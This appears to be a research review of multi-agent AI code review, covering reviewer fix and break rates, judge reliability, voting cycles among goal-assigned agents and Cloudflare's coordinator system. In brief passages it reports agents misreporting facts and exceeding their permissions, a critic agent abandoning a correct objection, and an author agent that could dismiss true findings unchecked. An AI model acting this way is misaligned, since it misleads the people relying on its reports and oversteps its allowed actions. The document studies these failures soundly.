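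The judge has had little checking. Qiu and Gill report that it agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.75. Kumar based that figure on 30 comments, and the judge's labels matched those assigned separately under the same written criteria on 25 of them. When a second model judged 127 comments from ten pull requests, the kappa between the two judges was 0.62. Errors at that rate don't necessarily favour any one method, but they make a difference of 0.03 harder to trust.

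The scores in *Adversarial Review* may not be comparable with Kumar's. All but one of the paper's methods reached an F1 of at least 0.495, which requires a recall of at least 33% even if every comment is a match. None of the eight models that Kumar tested found more than 31% of the issues people had raised, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30%. The two papers therefore probably counted matches differently.

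No independent team appears to have replicated the experiment, and it used a single model that Anthropic has since replaced. A stronger critic might give up fewer correct objections even without special rules, but it might also argue more persuasively for wrong ones.

### What a citation can prove

An accurate citation can still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose the critic answers the double-charge finding by citing a line that attaches a key to the payment request. If that line creates a new key for each attempt, the customer can still pay twice. The critic would have met the requirement for evidence, but the reviewer would be wrong to withdraw the finding.

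*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) found this gap between facts and verdicts in coding agents. In an experiment with 13 tasks, agents that reported the facts correctly did not always reach the right verdict. In another test, all 122 final labels that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded the agents' permissions. A protocol should therefore check separately that the cited code exists and that it proves the point. A simple program can do the first check, but the second needs a test or another judgement, which may contain the same mistake.

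Citing code is also harder when the defect is something missing. The payment call has no timeout, so there is no faulty line to point to. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gave AI reviewers nine real changes that each left out something necessary. Llama-8B accepted all nine when it saw only the edited lines, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the omissions. Even with the full record of the coding agent's work, Qwen-32B caught only 17%.

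Naming the missing behaviour raised GPT-4.1's catch rate on 15 artificial omissions from 53% to 100%, and Llama-8B's from 7% to 100%. But the researchers had created the omissions, so they knew what to name. On records of real work, the same kind of structured evidence raised both catches and false alarms. A reviewer given a list of things that might be missing will find more of the real omissions but also object to more code that is fine.

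More context doesn't always help either. Kumar found that all eight models scored lower when they received surrounding code and test outlines along with the edits. Even on problems that depended on surrounding code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so the additions may have crowded out some of the edits. An agent that opens the one file it needs might do better than one that receives a prepared bundle.

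When agents disagree about whether a defect exists, a test that can fail is better evidence than a quotation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends replacing claims that a reviewer has to read and trust with checks that it can run. A reviewer that reports the double charge would attach the test that uses the simulated payment provider. The author agent could dispute the test, but it couldn't change the result with confident wording.

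The same work warns that model-written tests can repeat the mistake in the code, as the author agent's original retry test did. The reviewer can reduce this risk by writing its own test from the task description before reading the author's, though a reviewer running on the same model may still make the same assumption independently.

### Rules that keep disagreement open

A protocol can also avoid false agreement by not requiring agreement. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system in which four agents use 14 labelled moves, such as proposing an idea, challenging it, grounding a claim in evidence and revising one's own position. The agents first write their views separately. If they still disagree when the rounds run out, a fallback rule picks an option. The final record includes the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision.

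Prakash tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 45 tasks, including software architecture, policy and risk analysis. On the 40 non-routine tasks, structured debate scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54). It did best when the agents had to combine partial information. That resembles a review in which the author has read the payment module and the reviewer knows about an earlier billing failure.

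But a single agent scored 0.60 points higher overall and used about 1/62 of the tokens. *DeliberationBench* (2026) likewise found that its deliberation protocols cost more and did worse than choosing the best single answer. Prakash couldn't separate the contributions of the labels, the phases and the other parts, so the result doesn't show that labelling the moves in an argument improves it.

The record of dissent may still be worth copying in a form that takes much less work. An agent reviewing the payment change could end with one line saying that it could not determine whether retries reuse the same key, and that the question should be reopened if a test shows two charges. The critic that withdrew its objection to the real defect had no such option, so once it changed its verdict to "agree", the final review did not show that it had ever objected.

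## When does a second agent make the code better, and when worse?

A second agent makes code better when it fixes more drafts than it breaks. That depends on how good the drafts are, how much freedom the reviewer has to change them, and whether either agent can run tests. In the most direct experiment so far, swapping the two models' roles reversed the result.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the contest-style benchmark also used in *Adversarial Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote a complete Python program for every problem. A reviewer agent then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The reviewer couldn't run code or question the agent that wrote the draft. Hidden tests determined whether the final program worked.

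| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86.2 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 135.8 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118.0 s |
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 38.5 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 67.9 s |
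| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112.4 s |

Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts, and neither improved Claude's. The gains for Codex are statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.001 with Claude as reviewer and 0.022 with Codex). So is the drop when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, but only barely (p = 0.046), and with one fewer broken draft it would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The two pairs in which one agent reviewed the other's drafts did not differ significantly (104 problems against 96, p = 0.144), so the experiment doesn't establish that one order is better than the other.

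No pairing of a writer and a reviewer beat Claude working alone. Codex with Claude as reviewer solved two fewer problems than Claude alone, cost almost twice as much and took 26 seconds longer. Review was worthwhile only if Codex had to write the draft. In that case, each additional problem solved cost about $1.40 with Claude as reviewer and about $0.95 with Codex reviewing itself, which also took 45 seconds less per problem.

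At least one of Claude's 26 fixes didn't change the program's logic. Claude removed the code fences, markers that set code apart from text, so that the evaluator could read the code. Xiang and colleagues describe only six cases and don't count how many fixes were like this, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

They also suggest that helpful reviewers make small repairs while harmful ones rewrite. Codex did replace a working solution of Claude's with a new design that failed. But their own table lists their example of Claude's careful editing as Codex reviewing itself. Codex also fixed one of Claude's failures by replacing the whole algorithm, and broke one of its own solutions by deleting a single safeguard. There are too few cases to judge from the size of an edit whether it will help.

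### The condition for a gain

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct before review, *f* the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *r* the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Then

pass rate after review = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *pr*

Review helps when (1 − *p*)*f* > *pr*. Moving every term with *p* to one side gives *f* > *p*(*f* + *r*), and so

*p* < *f* / (*f* + *r*)

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 faulty drafts (*f* = 78.8%) and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones (*r* = 6.0%). The threshold is therefore 92.9%, well above the 71.6% of Codex's drafts that were correct. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's 10 faulty drafts (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones (12.3%). That gives a threshold of 71.0%, but 91.4% of Claude's drafts were already correct.

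Ten faulty drafts are too few to estimate the fix rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even at 65%, with the same rate of breakage, the threshold would be only 84%, so Codex's review would still have made Claude's code worse.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to correct wrong ones. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gives the condition for a gain, which is that the fix rate *f* must exceed the breakage rate *r* multiplied by the odds that a draft is correct, *p*/(1 − *p*). If 75% of drafts are correct, the fix rate has to be more than three times the breakage rate, and if 95% are correct, more than 19 times. The fix rate can't exceed 100%, so a reviewer that breaks more than 1 in 19 correct drafts (5.3%) can't help an author whose drafts are 95% correct. Claude broke 6.0%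 of Codex's correct drafts, so even its review wouldn't help an author that accurate.

A project can't learn *f* and *r* from overall pass rates. In an earlier experiment that Reitich cites, GPT-4 tried to correct its own answers to 200 maths problems, and its number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. It could have broken eight right answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. To know which happened, a project has to test the same code before and after review and keep both results.

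### Why a reviewer's record may not carry over

The rates *f* and *r* are specific to each pairing of reviewer and author. Codex fixed 64% of its own faulty drafts and broke 7% of its correct ones. At those rates, its review of Claude's drafts would have caused a loss of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual loss was 8.6. At the rates Claude achieved on Codex's drafts, reviewing its own drafts would have produced a gain of 1.3 points, but there was no gain.

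Codex and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten faulty drafts when reviewing, so they differed only in how many correct drafts they broke, which was 13 for Codex and three for Claude. When the author agent is strong, a project should therefore care more about whether a reviewer leaves correct code alone than about how many defects it can find.

The faults that remain in a strong author's drafts may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. In its tests, the weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the strongest one. Even an accurate warning doesn't guarantee a repair. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong, and their accuracy was only 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided self-reflection.

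Claude's failure to improve its own drafts is consistent with *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which reports that stronger models become less useful at checking their own solutions and more useful at checking those of other model families. Shared errors could partly explain this, and they also make a second approval weaker evidence. Claude also spent more than twice as long on its first drafts as Codex did, so it may already have done most of the checks it would do when rereading them.

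A pair can look impressive simply because its author was weak. In one of Reitich's experiments, two small models solved 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then after seeing the other's worked solution. Mistral's score rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, only 1.4 points above the 83.8% that Llama 3.2 scored alone. Llama's score fell to 67.4%. A project that can choose its author should compare the pair with the better agent working alone, because the gain condition only compares the pair with the author's own drafts.

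Newer models have replaced both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the finding that Claude should review Codex will soon be out of date. The gain condition is arithmetic and applies to any pair of agents. It will become harder to meet in practice as author agents improve, because a larger *p* gives the reviewer more correct code to break and less faulty code to fix.

### Reviewing the same code again

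If *f* and *r* stayed the same in every round, repeated review would move the pass rate towards *f*/(*f* + *r*), whatever it was at the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this result. In the notation used here, the pass rate after *t* rounds is

*p*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *f* − *r*)ᵗ(*L* − *p*₀), where *L* = *f*/(*f* + *r*)

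The threshold for a gain is thus also the limit that scores approach under repeated review. With Claude as reviewer, Codex's drafts would go from 71.6% to 89.7% after one round and 92.4% after two, approaching 92.9%. With Codex as reviewer, Claude's drafts would fall from 91.4% to 82.8% and then 77.8%, approaching 71.0%.

Yang and colleagues found that actual accuracy closely followed the predicted curves for up to five rounds. But they tested older models that revised their own answers after being asked the question again, which is very different from two agents reviewing a pull request. In code review, *f* would probably fall after the first round because the easy faults would be gone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found almost no gain after the first revision, even when a different model did the revising. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models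 often failed to recognise that their answers were correct and changed them to wrong ones in later rounds.

### When the reviewer may only comment

The reviewers in Xiang's experiment could break a program directly because they had to submit the final version. A reviewer limited to comments can do harm only if the author acts on a bad one. But the benefit is also less certain, because the reviewer has to find the defect and describe it well enough for the author to fix it.

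In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured whether an AI reviewer's comments led to working repairs. They took problems that people had raised in real pull requests and wrote a test for each that failed on the original code and passed once someone had fixed the problem. The AI reviewer then commented on the original pull request, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, used the comments to revise the code. The final set had 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

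Revisions based on Claude Code's comments passed 32.1% of the tests, compared with 24.8% for Devin, 23.1% for the open-source PR-Agent and 20.1% for Codex. At least one of the four succeeded on 41.5% of the tests. Still, people who checked 92 of the comments judged 77 useful, often because they raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't.

Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the revising agent the original human comments and kept only those that led it to pass the test, which reduced the number of comments from 481 to 234. Some tests may have required too specific a repair, but the agent evidently couldn't always turn a person's valid criticism into the expected code.

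The ranking of the reviewers also depends on what the tests check. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the source code for an expected change, and only 42 run it. In one example, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400, and the revision failed because the test required the unlimited type. On the tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%, so Claude Code's lead over Codex comes entirely from the tests that inspect the source.

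The benchmark measures something close to *f* but doesn't measure *r*, because all of its tests fail on the original code and so can't show that a revision broke something that used to work. Claude Code and Devin each left an average of 7.3 comments per pull request. If 16% of those were not useful, as in the sample of 92, an author agent that followed every comment would act on about one unhelpful comment per pull request.

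### When the author may refuse

A right to refuse helps only if the author is better than chance at telling good findings from bad ones. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of the edits that would fix faulty code and a share *b* of those that would break correct code. The threshold becomes

*af* / (*af* + *br*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the threshold doesn't change. An author that refuses findings at random therefore reduces the gain or loss but can't turn a loss into a gain. For Codex's review to produce a net gain, Claude would have had to keep all three helpful edits and refuse at least 11 of the 13 harmful ones.

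Human developers often reject an AI reviewer's findings. Lin and colleagues found that developers accepted 36.4% of the CodeRabbit comments they responded to. An author agent might accept the same share but choose the wrong comments.

The reviewer can also decline to intervene. Xiang and colleagues allowed their reviewer to return a correct draft unchanged, but it still had to produce a whole program every time. They suggest making it decide whether a change is necessary before it writes any code. This could prevent some pointless edits, but the reviewer would still have to recognise correct code, and the experiment doesn't show that it can.

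Reviewers sometimes edit code that already works. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer checked solutions to 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed 86 of the 405 that passed the tests both before and after review. The tests detected no damage from these edits, but each edit risked causing some.

In a smaller comparison on 44 of these tasks, the author agent solved 33 without review and 32 after an ordinary review. The one-task difference could easily be due to chance, but the review still took an average of almost ten minutes and generated about 46,000 tokens.

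### When either agent can run tests

Running a correct program can expose many of the mistaken objections that lead a reviewer to break it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. The reasons included imagined crashes and off-by-one errors, needless worry about rounding, and complaints about speed when there was no speed requirement. A reviewer that claims the program will crash on an empty list can run it on one to check. The complaints about speed are harder to dismiss, and Xiang's prompt invited them by asking the reviewer to look for inefficiencies.

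The project can also use tests to choose which version to keep. If the reviewer says the payment code can charge a customer twice, the project can require a test that fails on the author's draft and passes on the revision, and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else broke. If these tests caught every broken revision, *r* would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, so review could never lower the pass rate. Real tests miss some broken revisions, and the condition then depends on how many they miss.

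Tests written by a model can instead cause working code to break. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a LeetCode solution that passed all the public and hidden tests but failed tests a model had generated, because the model based them on its own unreliable reference solution. The paper's method estimates how reliable each reference solution is and discards its tests if the score is below 0.95. This method had the highest pass rate of those compared, while ConTested, which also relied on generated feedback, did worse than leaving the code unchanged.

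Other material from a second model can be just as risky. Reitich had a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. It broke 100 when it also received material that another model had produced to help it. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether the material would have helped with those.

### Adding more agents

Teams of agents don't reliably beat a single agent with the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. In the other three kinds, a coordinating agent checked the work, the agents debated one another, or both.

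The best team raised the score on financial analysis from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, because its agents could research regulations, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. The average change across all the tasks was close to zero.

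Using several agents showed little benefit in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a single agent solved 52.2% of issues, the three kinds of team whose agents communicated solved 49.4% to 51.1%, and teams whose agents worked independently solved 44.4%. Each model attempted only 20 issues with each structure, so differences of one to three points mean little. The teams were also not author and reviewer pairs, and they divided a fixed computing budget between agents, whereas Xiang's experiment gave the reviewer additional computing time.

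Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The direction of this effect fits the gain condition, since a higher *p* leaves less to fix. But 45% is not a general limit for code review, as Claude's review helped Codex at 71.6%. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the estimated decline in benefit as single-agent performance rises was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks.

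The same study reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in mistakes. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, independent teams failed on 55.6% of issues and single agents on 47.8%.

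Checking reduced some kinds of error. Teams with a coordinator overlooked previously established information in 8.3% of cases, compared with at least 15.8% for a single agent. But they averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved less than a third as many successes per token.

Whether a project has too many agents depends on what it measures. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that when a fixed budget is split among more than three or four agents, each has too little capacity to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which the project pays for, kept rising with every agent added.

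## Can agents rank priorities that no test can settle?

Agents can rank engineering work sensibly once someone has told them the project's values. They can't infer those values from the code or establish them by arguing with each other. Disputes over facts and disputes over goals are easy to confuse because both tend to appear as disagreements about a priority label. A reviewer agent that labels a defect P1 may estimate the risk to be higher than the author agent does, or it may give the same risk more weight.

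### When better facts would change the order

Suppose the shop's code has two defects. Defect A has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 loss and takes four hours to fix. Defect B has a 30% chance of causing a $3,000 loss and takes one hour to fix. The expected loss avoided per hour of work is the chance of the loss times its size, divided by the hours the fix takes.

| Defect | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Hours to fix | Avoided per hour |
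|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | 4 | $1,000 |
| A, if half as likely | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | 4 | $500 |
| B | 30% | $3,000 | $900 | 1 | $900 |

A ranks first, at $1,000 to B's $900, but if A's true probability is 1%, B ranks first. The order flips at 1.8%, so two agents whose estimates differ by less than half a percentage point can reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning incorrectly.

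Evidence could settle this dispute. If A happens only when a server restarts during a refund, an agent can check the server logs to see how often restarts and refunds coincide. Counting failures is harder, because telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes roughly 1,300 comparable cases by the usual statistical standards. An agent without that much data should give a range for the risk and explain that the order of priorities depends on where in that range the true value falls.

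The calculation also depends on choices that the team can't settle by checking logs. Value per hour is the right measure only if other useful work fills the remaining time. If the team has four hours and nothing else to do, fixing A is better even at the lower probability, because it avoids an expected loss of $2,000, compared with $900 for B. Ranking by expected loss also means treating a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $2,000. A large company can reasonably do that, but a shop with $150,000 in the bank might fix A first at either probability, because it wouldn't survive the loss.

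### When better facts leave the order open

Suppose three agents have to rank three tasks: closing a hole in the login system, speeding up the checkout page and finishing a gift-card feature. They agree on how much work each task would take and what it would achieve, but each is responsible for a different goal.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Login fix | Checkout speed | Gift cards |
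| Performance | Checkout speed | Gift cards | Login fix |
| Delivery | Gift cards | Login fix | Checkout speed |

The security agent puts gift cards last because they give thieves something new to steal. The performance agent puts the login fix last because it adds a step to every login, and the delivery agent puts checkout speed last because nobody has promised it to a customer. They then vote on each pair of tasks:

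- The login fix beats checkout speed by two votes to one (security and delivery against performance).
- Checkout speed beats gift cards by two votes to one (security and performance against delivery).
- Gift cards beat the login fix by two votes to one (performance and delivery against security).

Whichever task the project picks, a majority of agents would prefer another one. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences form a loop even though each agent's own ranking is consistent.

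Many rules would break the cycle, but they produce different winners. If the agents vote between two tasks and then between the winner and the third, the task left out of the first vote always wins. A rule that puts security first selects the login fix. Giving two points for first place and one for second produces a three-way tie. Under the same scoring, if the delivery agent's ranking counts twice, gift cards win with five points and the login fix comes second with four.

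A rule that treats the agents alike and the tasks alike can only declare a tie or draw lots here. If we replace "login fix" with "checkout speed", "checkout speed" with "gift cards" and "gift cards" with "login fix" throughout the table, we get the same three rankings attached to different agents, so the rule has no basis for preferring one task. Any other rule favours an agent, a task or an order of voting, and choosing such a rule is a policy decision about which goal should give way.

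Choosing who votes is a policy decision too. Without the delivery agent, gift cards lose to checkout speed by two votes to none.

Argument can still help if a ranking is based on a factual mistake. If the performance agent learned that the extra login step takes a few milliseconds, it might move the login fix up to second place. The login fix would then beat both other tasks and the cycle would disappear. But when the agents have the facts right, more discussion can change their rankings only by getting one of them to abandon the goal it was given.

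### One agent with the last word

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, avoids votes by letting one agent judge what the others find. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the process:

1. An engineer opens a merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request. A program sorts it by size and by the files it touches. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches files that look security-related, gets the full set.
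2. Up to seven specialist agents inspect the change. They cover areas such as security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases and the company's engineering rules. Their prompts also list what to ignore, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions.
3. Each specialist grades its findings as critical (will cause an outage or is exploitable), warning (a measurable regression or concrete risk) or suggestion.
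4. A coordinating agent removes duplicates, drops speculative findings and judges how serious the rest are. If it is unsure about one, it reads the source code.
5. The coordinator applies a fixed rubric to what is left.

| What is left | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
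| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Block the merge |

The specialists report to the coordinator and don't debate one another, so they never need to reach a consensus. One critical finding that the coordinator keeps outweighs any number of favourable reviews. No specialist argues for the deadline, but the rubric favours approval, and a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval whatever the agents found.

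Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per merge request including repeat reviews. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests.

That 0.6% is not an error rate, because an engineer can also satisfy a false finding with a needless edit or dismiss it with a reply. The system treats a finding as resolved if the engineer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", but if the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the reasons and may argue back. A refusal without reasons therefore gets less scrutiny than one with reasons. This may be fine when the engineer is accountable for the code, but an author agent could use the same reply to close a true finding without checking it.

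The post doesn't give the number of correct findings, and its counts are not fully consistent. It reports 159,103 findings, but its breakdown by specialist adds up to 145,207, of which 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. It also says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the breakdown gives 8.6% for the code quality reviewer. The account is the company's own and includes no comparison with a single reviewer, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

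Cloudflare reports that its first attempt, a single prompt asking a model to find bugs, produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling that was already there. Its current reviewers still struggle with bugs that depend on timing, and they can't verify that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated. They also lack the full context for why engineers designed a system a certain way, and disputes about priorities are often about those reasons.

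The severity scale has gaps as well. A retry that charges a customer twice causes no outage and gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so the definitions make it a warning, and a merge with a single warning is still approved. The coordinator would block the merge only if it counted the double charge as a risk to production safety, and the rubric leaves that decision to the coordinator.

Assigning reviewers by the size of a change could make this worse. For example, moving the line that creates the payment key into the retry loop is a tiny edit, so one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator model would handle it unless the file's path looks security-related.

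### Do models' labels match anyone else's?

Most research on severity labels concerns security flaws, because these have a public scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a score from 0 to 10. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general-purpose models scored more than 31,000 published flaws. Accuracy varied with the model and the question, and ChatGPT-5 was the most precise. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) reports that the models' errors in that study were correlated, which the researchers attributed to vague descriptions. A second model that confirms a severity score may therefore have been misled by the same vague description.

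Two models do sometimes correct each other on a simpler question. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) tested whether GPT and Gemini could identify bug reports that concerned security. Depending on the project, both were right on about 68% to 87% of the reports, and only one was right on about 10% to 26%. These were yes-or-no labels, though, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would grade urgency.

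*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that models match published scores better when they answer each CVSS question separately than when they give one number. It also found that they are more consistent when they grade related flaws together. A reviewer agent could use both techniques by stating the likelihood, the damage and the number of affected customers for each finding, and by grading all its findings together at the end.

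But the review cautions that matching a published score mostly shows that a model has learned how the scale works. None of the 23 studies ran a controlled comparison with analysts' decisions as the outcome. The published scores also leave out much of what a project needs to know. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) explains that they use only the characteristics of a flaw that are the same for every user. A flaw in a refund tool gets the same score at a shop that handles thousands of refunds a day as at one that has switched the tool off.

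Human labels are an unreliable standard. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 51% of duplicate reports had inconsistent severities, even though duplicates describe the same bug. A model that always gave the same bug the same severity could not match all of those labels.

Models match people better when someone has written the standard down. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), an AI reviewer judged whether code broke explicit requirements and agreed with the majority of human reviewers 85.2% of the time (kappa 0.71). *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 25 patches on which a model disagreed with the consensus of human raters. Nine of these disagreements were over an unwritten standard, namely whether to accept changes that went beyond the core issue. The human raters were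 themselves unanimous on only 81 of 115 patches before discussion.

A model's priorities can also depend on how someone asks for them. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) asked models how important various values were, then had them rank concrete requirements, and the answers didn't always match. Most models did not rate safety as extremely important for marketing or streaming in the abstract, but ranked it high among the requirements. In banking, transparency was rated high in the abstract but ranked low among the requirements. To find out how an agent will prioritise, a project should therefore give it real tasks to rank, since its stated principles may be a poor guide.

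There is little direct evidence on whether reviewer agents exaggerate severity. They have a reason to exaggerate when only issues with the top severity labels reach the author agent or block a merge. But they may also understate severity. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 163 reviews named a specific functional concern and still passed the patch.

A label can also cover too many findings to be useful. Cloudflare has another agent that reviews technical designs before anyone writes the code. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that this agent graded 65% of its findings "major", 29% "minor" and 6% "critical". Even if all those grades are right, a label that covers two thirds of the findings doesn't help an engineer decide which to read first. To test directly for grade inflation, researchers could give reviewer agents the same defects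 under two policies, one that shows the author every finding and one that hides the minor ones, and check whether the grades are higher under the second.

### Agents that negotiate for a goal

Two experiments gave agents conflicting goals on purpose. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents one priority: safety, efficiency, energy use, trustworthiness (security and privacy) or responsibility (ethics and regulation). The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini and wrote requirements for five systems, including a self-driving car and a cash machine. When two requirements conflicted, one agent made a proposal, others criticised it and a coordinator drafted a revision, for up to three rounds.

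For the self-driving car, the safety agent requested up to 500 milliseconds to combine and check the sensor readings, while the efficiency agent insisted on 30. They agreed on a fast check within 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases, a thorough background check of up to 500 milliseconds for anomalies, and a fallback that let the car keep planning in the meantime. A single limit of, say, 100 milliseconds would have been too slow for the efficiency agent and still not have given the safety agent enough time.

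The argument over the payment timeout has a similar solution. The shop could tell the customer after two seconds that the payment is pending and keep waiting in the background for thirty seconds. Finding a design like this is probably the most useful thing agents can do in a dispute over goals, because it reduces how much the project has to give up.

QUARE's agents resolved only 25.0% of the conflicts they detected, compared with 66.7% for MARE, an older system that the team rebuilt for comparison. The team attributes the lower rate to QUARE detecting 3.2 times as many conflicts. On those averages, QUARE resolved about 1.2 times as many conflicts as MARE and left about seven times as many open. Preset weights, equal for every goal by default, then settled the remaining three quarters of QUARE's conflicts, so those outcomes depended on a configuration setting rather than on the agents' arguments.

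QUARE's final requirements covered 98.2% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, about twice as many as MARE's, but Cheng and colleagues credit this mainly to a later step that looks up the standards. The quality scores are also doubtful. A language model scored the feasibility of QUARE's requirements at 4.97 out of 5 and MARE's at 3.73, but two people who rated a sample of 74 requirements scored the two systems almost equally, at 4.30 and 4.27.

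The same group then tried formal logic in *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which treats each proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that can attack others. An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat everything that does. Acceptance depends only on which arguments attack which, so the results can be odd. In the sensor dispute, the rules accepted the final design but also reinstated the original 500-millisecond proposal, because both arguments against it had been defeated. A later step had to merge the original proposal with the final design.

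Three raters scored ArgRE's justifications at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without the formal rules. The higher score is unsurprising, because the raters saw the full chain of arguments for ArgRE and only a list of requirements for the other version. ArgRE's decisions were not clearly better. Coverage of the standards was 84.7% with the formal rules and 98.2% without them, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.068).

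ArgRE also reached a deadlock similar to the voting cycle. In an additional round, the efficiency agent's fast check conflicted with the energy agent's power limit, and each argument attacked the other. Cheng and colleagues tried two rules for resolving the conflict. The cautious rule rejected both requirements and flagged the gap for a person. The other followed a preset order (safety, then efficiency, then energy), so it kept the fast check and postponed the power limit. Across all five systems, the cautious rule covered 78.3% of the standards' clauses, and the preset order covered 86.2%. The logic showed exactly where the deadlock was, but someone had to choose the rule for breaking it. The source of the preset order is unclear, because the paper lists equal weights for efficiency and energy in this system.

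Neither experiment tests whether argument improves a ranking, because neither had an expert ranking to compare the results with. No published experiment appears to have tested this. A suitable one would ask the people responsible for a project to rank its real backlog, then compare their ranking with three others: a single agent's, a combination of several agents' separate rankings, and one that the agents reached after arguing. The people would first have to agree on a ranking, and they might not, given the 51% figure for duplicate bug reports.

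### What the repository leaves out

Code shows what a system does but seldom why one part of it matters more than another. A contract that promises gift cards to a retailer by 1 December could settle the order of the three tasks, but it is probably in somebody's email. How large a loss the company could survive may not be written down anywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 32% of developers linked incorrect AI feedback to missing implicit knowledge of the project, and 28% to code or documentation outside the pull request.

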